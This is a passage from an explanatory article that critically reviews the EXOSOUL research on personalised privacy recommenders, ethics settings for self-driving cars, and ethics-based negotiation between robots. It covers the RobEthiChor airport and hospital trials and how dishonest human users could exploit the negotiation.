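The researchers then grouped people with similar answers into three profiles, which they named inattentive, attentive and solicitous. A neural network assigned people to these profiles with AUCs of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.76. This looks much better partly because the profiles came from the same kind of data that the network used to predict them. The personality types in the student survey had the same problem.

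To find the most useful questions, the researchers repeated the grouping with different sets of items and measured how tight and well separated the groups were. They concluded that the generic questions worked best when combined with six questions from the app set that could apply anywhere, such as whether the user trusts the company with her information. In the abstract, they call this a "compact set" of general questions that distinguishes users better than a complex set of questions about fitness.

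The researchers' own results don't support this very well. The app questions gave the tightest groups, followed by the fitness questions, and the generic questions alone did worse than either. Adding the six questions helped, but the combined set has 135 items, more than the 113 about the app. When the researchers kept only the items relevant to privacy, the fitness questions did best. These results favour the view that privacy preferences depend on context, which counts against the project's aim of deriving them from general morals.

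Tight groups may also be the wrong goal. Among the subsets of generic items, the time people spent on the questionnaire and the simulator produced the best grouping. Slow and fast respondents may be easy to tell apart, but separating them doesn't show what they want to keep private.

### Predicting the remaining settings

The same researchers built PisaRec, a program that recommends privacy settings in much the way that a film site recommends films. It finds people in the user's profile group whose settings resemble hers, and estimates whether she would allow something from whether they did. Each setting counts as 1 if a person allows it and 0 if she denies it. The estimate is:

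her average + Σ[(neighbour's setting − neighbour's average) × similarity] / Σ similarity

Suppose a user allows half of what apps request, so her average is 0.5. One neighbour, with similarity 0.8, allows location sharing and has an average of 0.4. Another, with similarity 0.6, denies it and has an average of 0.3. The estimate for her location sharing is 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.6) / 1.4, or about 0.71. Subtracting the averages matters because a "yes" from someone who rarely allows anything is stronger evidence than one from someone who allows everything.

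To test PisaRec, the researchers hid some of each person's settings and checked how well it could recover them. Precision is the share of recommendations that matched the person's actual settings, and recall is the share of hidden settings that PisaRec found.

| Share of settings already known | Highest precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | below 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.73 |

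The program was least accurate for people who had chosen few settings, and they need it most. Even at the best precision in the table, about one recommendation in seven was wrong, and a wrong recommendation could release data that the user wanted to keep private. The researchers varied the number of neighbours and the length of the list, but didn't compare PisaRec with a simple rule such as allowing whatever most people allow, so it is hard to tell how much the personal profiles contributed.

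Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2024) published the journal version in *Automated Software Engineering*. They had planned to try the profiles on travel and internet-connected devices, but the project's more recent papers on preferences deal with general moral questions. Researchers elsewhere have continued working on profiles for connected devices. In *A User-Centric Approach to Usable Privacy for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms*, Romare (2025) studies the privacy concerns of people who use services that link such devices so that an event in one triggers an action in another.

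### Other privacy assistants

The closest alternative to PisaRec is the Personalized Privacy Assistant, which Bin Liu and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It asks a new user a few questions, matches her with a profile derived from other people's app settings, and recommends permissions. In a trial that Scoccia and colleagues cite, users adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. This figure can't be compared directly with PisaRec's precision, because Liu's users could accept or reject each suggestion, while PisaRec had to reproduce choices people had already made. Some of Liu's users may have accepted suggestions simply because the software offered them.

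Di Ruscio and colleagues object to learning from past settings because these may show what an app let people do rather than what they believed. The criticism is fair, but their alternative has a similar weakness, since a fitness questionnaire also offers only the options its designers thought of.

Any assistant of this kind may also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. Di Ruscio and colleagues describe research by Shomir Wilson and others in which people's starting profile had a lasting effect on how they shared their location. They also cite experiments by Laura Brandimarte and others, who found that people disclose more when they feel they control the release of their information, even if this exposes them to greater risk. AFP's users felt more secure and were more willing to use the apps, so some might share more data than they would have without AFP.

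## Acting on the user's behalf in cars and robots

A phone can easily give an app a less exact location. Cars and robots are harder, because an exoskeleton has to intervene before a decision becomes a movement. The ethical actuator would do this between the machine's decision-making system and its brakes or motors.

### Between the decision and the brakes

In the slides for her Pisa talk, *Quale digitale, quale impatto sociale?*, Inverardi (2021) showed how EXOSOUL might fit into a car. She took a published reference architecture for automated driving and marked the interfaces that a manufacturer would provide for personalisation. She also noted that a car has a finite number of actions but acts in a potentially infinite number of contexts. Braking to avoid a pedestrian, for example, has a different moral weight from braking at a red light.

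A command to turn the wheel by four degrees has no moral meaning in itself, so the actuator would also need information about what the car is trying to do. Blocking a command isn't always safe. If the actuator blocks a turn into a parking space, the car can wait or drive on, but if it blocks braking, the car may kill someone. An actuator that only blocks commands is therefore best suited to slow decisions with a harmless alternative.

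In Inverardi's example of the two rental cars, the closer car would take the parking space by default. Its passenger can give up the space to someone who is ill only if the other car sends that information and the closer car accepts such messages. The exoskeleton in the closer car then has to work out what its passenger would want and block the turn, and the car's own software has to find another space. Neither the exoskeleton nor the car's software can check that the other passenger is really ill.

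The example remains a thought experiment. Neither the slides nor the team's papers on negotiation describe a car or driving simulator fitted with an ethical actuator, and the team tested negotiation with small robots.

### Should passengers choose how a car crashes?

The best-known moral question about self-driving cars concerns accidents in which somebody will die whatever the car does. The Exosoul team treats these as a limiting case on its site, but such accidents raise the question of whether people should be able to personalise a car's ethics at all.

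Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a control with three settings. In the altruistic setting, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In the egoistic setting it does the opposite, and in the impartial setting it minimises the number of deaths. They also described a continuous version, in which the passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the course with the lower result.

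Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. If the passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's 0.4, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The car chooses the lower score, so it drives on. With equal weights, the scores are 0.25 and 0.35, and it swerves.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had argued for one mandatory setting for all self-driving cars, which would minimise the risk of harm to everyone. Their main argument is that personal settings lead to a prisoner's dilemma. Each passenger is safer with a selfish setting, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses a selfish setting, cars kill several people to save one passenger, and everyone is in more danger than if all cars were impartial.

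Contissa and colleagues answer that many people may refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting, even though self-driving cars could be much safer than human drivers. They cite 2015 surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to disapprove of a law imposing the impartial setting. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many people would keep driving ordinary cars, but the surveys measured attitudes rather than purchases.

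For crashes, the case for a mandatory setting seems stronger, because the selfish setting endangers people outside the car who have no say in it. Contissa and colleagues themselves doubt that the law would accept a car that is certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. The lower that limit, the closer the knob comes to a mandatory setting. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues on both utilitarian and deontological grounds for having neither a knob nor a mandatory setting.

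Legislators have only partly addressed this issue. Germany led the world in regulating self-driving cars with a 2021 act, but Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". If a law did impose a crash setting, the decision would become hard ethics, and an exoskeleton could not change it.

The prisoner's dilemma matters much less in a car park. If every passenger refuses to give way, the closer car takes the space, as it would have without exoskeletons. Personal settings can improve on that result and can hardly make it worse, so they are much better suited to parking than to crashes.

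### Who is responsible when the software guesses wrong?

The ethical knob provides the best legal argument for the project's claim that liability can move from producers to users. In many legal systems, a driver who kills someone to save her own life can plead necessity. It is doubtful that a programmer who makes the same choice in advance could do so, because he is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think that no legal system would let a programmer decide to sacrifice several pedestrians for one passenger. The knob returns the choice to the person whose life is at risk, who might escape punishment but still owe compensation. Insurers could also charge her more for a selfish setting. The manufacturer would remain liable if the knob allowed illegal settings.

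The argument depends on the passenger turning the knob herself, but an exoskeleton would often infer her preference from other answers. Suppose it infers a weight of 0.6 for a passenger who values her own life and a stranger's equally. In the accident above, the car drives on when she would have wanted it to swerve. She didn't choose to save herself over the pedestrian, so it would be unfair to blame her for that choice, and she could hardly defend it as her own. The carmaker only applied the setting it received. The obvious party to hold responsible is the company that made the profiling software, which would move liability from one producer to another.

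The company could strengthen its position by asking her to approve the inferred profile first. But approving a long list of settings is much like accepting cookies on a website, which Inverardi doesn't regard as real control. The project's claim is therefore plausible for choices the user makes knowingly, but weak for choices software makes for her.

### Two users, two sets of preferences

An actuator in a car can enforce its passenger's preferences, but those preferences may conflict with those of a passenger in another car. In *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!*, Memon, Scoccia and colleagues (2023) proposed ethics-based negotiation, in which two systems exchange offers until they settle a conflict based on their users' ethical profiles. In their example, two cars compete for the nearest parking space at a hospital while both passengers have an emergency.

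In this design, a profile is a list of principles in order of importance. The car predicts the outcome of each possible task and checks it against the profile and the traffic rules. It then accepts the mutually acceptable offer that best preserves the principles relevant to the task. If every option violates something, it chooses the least serious violation. If the cars can't agree, they follow hard ethics alone.

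"Best preserves" can mean different things. If one offer violates a user's most important principle and another violates the next two in importance, a tactic that protects the most important principle picks the second offer, while a tactic that minimizes the number of violations picks the first. The 2023 paper lists such tactics without choosing one and leaves the implementation to future work.

### Grades, offers and a lift

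*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) supplied the implementation and replaced the ranking with grades that software can add up. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Systems and Software*, and Inverardi is one of its five authors. In its main example, two robots at an airport are taking passengers in wheelchairs to their gates. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Both robots need a lift that holds only one wheelchair and its robot.

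The method uses four kinds of information:

- The context is a set of facts about the situation, such as the location, the flight time and the gate.
- The user status is a set of conditions that are true or false, such as "injured" or "elderly".
- The ethical profile is a set of dispositions, such as "give precedence to injured people". The user grades each one separately for each context, so Alice gives this one 3 at the airport and 4 in a hospital.
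- The ethical impact of a task is the sum of the grades of the dispositions that a person's conditions activate. A grade counts as negative if the task goes against the disposition.

An offer names the task that the sender wants to carry out and some of its user's conditions. To protect privacy, the first offer reveals one condition and each later offer adds one more, starting with those linked to the highest grades. The profiles themselves never leave the robots. The robot that receives an offer calculates:

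utility = impact of the sender's disclosed conditions − impact of all the receiver's own conditions

The robot uses its own user's grades for both parts. If the utility is above 0, the robot accepts the offer and lets the other robot go first. Otherwise, it rejects the offer and sends its own next one. A robot with nothing left to reveal sends empty offers while it waits for the other to finish. When neither has anything left to reveal, the negotiation ends without agreement and a built-in rule applies, such as first come, first served. Emergencies and the operator's own priorities can override the negotiation at any point.

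At the airport, Alice grades precedence for the elderly at 2, for the injured at 3 and for people in an emergency at 5. Bob's robot first reveals that Bob is elderly. Alice's robot calculates a utility of 2 − 3 = −1, so it rejects the offer and replies that Alice is injured. Bob's robot rejects that offer. It has detected a gate change, so its next offer adds that Bob has an emergency. The utility is now (2 + 5) − 3 = 4, and Alice's robot lets Bob go first.

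The paper prints the first calculation as 2 − 4 = −2, although its table and an earlier passage give Alice a 3 rather than a 4. The extra point may come from a fear of flying that the example mentions but the table doesn't grade. Alice's robot reaches the same decisions with either number.

The outcome in this example depends heavily on adding the grades. Alice also gives 2 to people travelling with a pet, so an elderly man with a dog scores 4 and goes ahead of her even though he has no emergency. She may think that a dog is a reason to let someone go first only when nobody is injured, but a sum of grades can't express that condition.

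The formula uses a grade such as Alice's 3 to represent both her willingness to give way to an injured stranger and the strength of her own claim when she is injured. Someone who would always help other injured people but never ask for help herself can't record that preference. And if each user considers the other's need greater than their own, each robot may accept the other's first offer, so the robot that sends its offer first wins.

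### Trials on two robots

Memon and colleagues built the system on ROS, the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots. When the robot's controller detects that another robot needs the same thing, it calls the negotiation software to determine which should go first, then carries out the result. The software deals with whole tasks, such as taking the lift, because users can understand those better than movements of an arm. An ethical actuator, by contrast, would intercept commands on their way to the wheels. Working with whole tasks avoids the problem of judging low-level commands, but it relies on the manufacturer's controller to call the software and carry out the result.

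The researchers installed the software on two TurtleBot 4s, small wheeled robots used for research. They invented ten people, defined 27 possible conditions and 17 dispositions, and wrote a profile for each person in each of two settings, an airport and a hospital. The robots negotiated four times for each of the 45 possible pairs of people in each setting, for a total of 360 runs.

| | Airport | Hospital |
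|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Runs with agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| Runs without agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

Negotiations took 0.672 seconds on average and 1.069 at most. Sixteen pairs had different results in the two settings. Every result matched the one a researcher had worked out by hand and a colleague had checked independently.

This is good evidence that the software follows its rules. The agreement rate is much less informative. Repeated runs for the same pair always ended the same way, so the 360 runs amount to 90 different cases, with agreement in 35 of 45 at the airport and 33 of 45 in the hospital. Those shares also depend on the profiles the researchers invented, and other profiles could easily have produced more or less agreement.

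One hospital case shows how fine the margins can be. In the trials, Alice is also pregnant and Bob is also injured, and Alice won. The conditions in the two profiles suggest a score of 14 to 13 by Bob's grades, if prenatal care and age-related illness both count as medical needs:

| Condition | Alice's claim | Bob's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | 3 | 3 |
| Medical needs | 4 | 4 |
| Emotional distress | 3 | 3 |
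| Pregnant | 3 | – |
| Crowd stress | 1 | – |
| Elderly | – | 1 |
| Non-native speaker | – | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 13 |

Alice's pregnancy and dislike of crowds decide the result. Memon and colleagues attribute it to Bob's readiness to give way to people who are injured or have medical needs, but Bob has both conditions himself, so they cancel out. Alice has to reveal everything in her column to win, because without the single point for crowd stress the two claims are equal and Bob's robot refuses. If Bob had graded one of these dispositions one point differently, there might have been no agreement.

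To test how the method scales, the researchers generated random users with 25 to 300 dispositions. Negotiation time grew roughly in line with the number of rounds, while profile size alone made little difference. With 100 dispositions and 100 true conditions, negotiation on the robots took 11.5 seconds on average, and moving the software to an external computer cut this to 6.25 seconds. Such users are unrealistic, and none of the invented people had more than eight true conditions.

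These times are short enough for a lift or a car park. On the road, a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres in 0.67 seconds, so the method would need to start well before a conflict became urgent.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no profiles from real users and didn't test whether people would accept the outcomes. They also warn that their own bias may have affected the grades, and that a scale from 1 to 5 may have reduced the number of agreements. They didn't compare negotiation with other methods, because they knew of no similar system. They could still have asked people whether they preferred the results of negotiation or of first come, first served.

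### What a dishonest user could gain

Users select their own conditions in an app, and the acceptance rule treats every disclosed condition as true. If Bob had plenty of time but claimed an emergency, he would still score 7 with Alice and take the lift. The person who receives an offer can also benefit from a false claim. If Alice added an emergency of her own, her claim would rise to 3 + 5 = 8, and her robot would refuse Bob's offer of 7. She would then win if Bob's robot accepted her claim. Otherwise, first come, first served would apply.

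A selfish user can take advantage of others without lying. If she sets all her grades to 0, the utility of every offer is 0 − 0 = 0. Her robot gives way only when the utility is above 0, so it never does. Other people's robots still evaluate her conditions using their owners' more generous grades, so she can benefit from those users' kindness without returning it, much as a selfish driver would benefit from other people's impartial cars.

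Some lies would be easy to catch. The robots scan boarding cards and track flight times, so an airline could confirm that a passenger is late without revealing anything else about him. Proving an injury or a fear of crowds would take medical evidence, and many people would rather wait for the next lift than supply it.

Revealing one condition at a time protects users' privacy best when they agree early. If they never agree, each robot ends up sending every condition its user was willing to share, which happened in 88 of the 360 runs. A passenger could disclose her pregnancy and her distress and still have to wait. Memon and colleagues mention encryption methods that could reduce this exposure but didn't build them into the system.

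### More than two people

RobEthiChor handles two robots at a time. If Alice lets Bob go first, the people waiting behind her also wait longer, and nobody has asked them. In the parking example, a third car could take the space while the first two are still negotiating.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes what including such people would require. Inverardi is not one of its four authors, but three of them also worked on RobEthiChor. Its example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights give better data, but they also disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people living nearby, who may never deal with the drone directly. The drone would have to take account of those people, and of preferences that are uncertain or change with the season.

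The paper also calls for negotiation that handles values such as privacy and sustainability "without collapsing them into a single utility function". RobEthiChor does collapse values this way when it adds up grades. The paper sets out a research agenda but offers no replacement for this method. One question on the agenda is how systems can update ethical preferences from feedback without enabling manipulation.

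Another question is how to keep records that let people check why a system made a particular trade-off. Such records would help expose false claims and settle who was responsible for a bad decision. But RobEthiChor protects privacy by deleting the offers once a negotiation ends, which also removes the evidence of what each side claimed.
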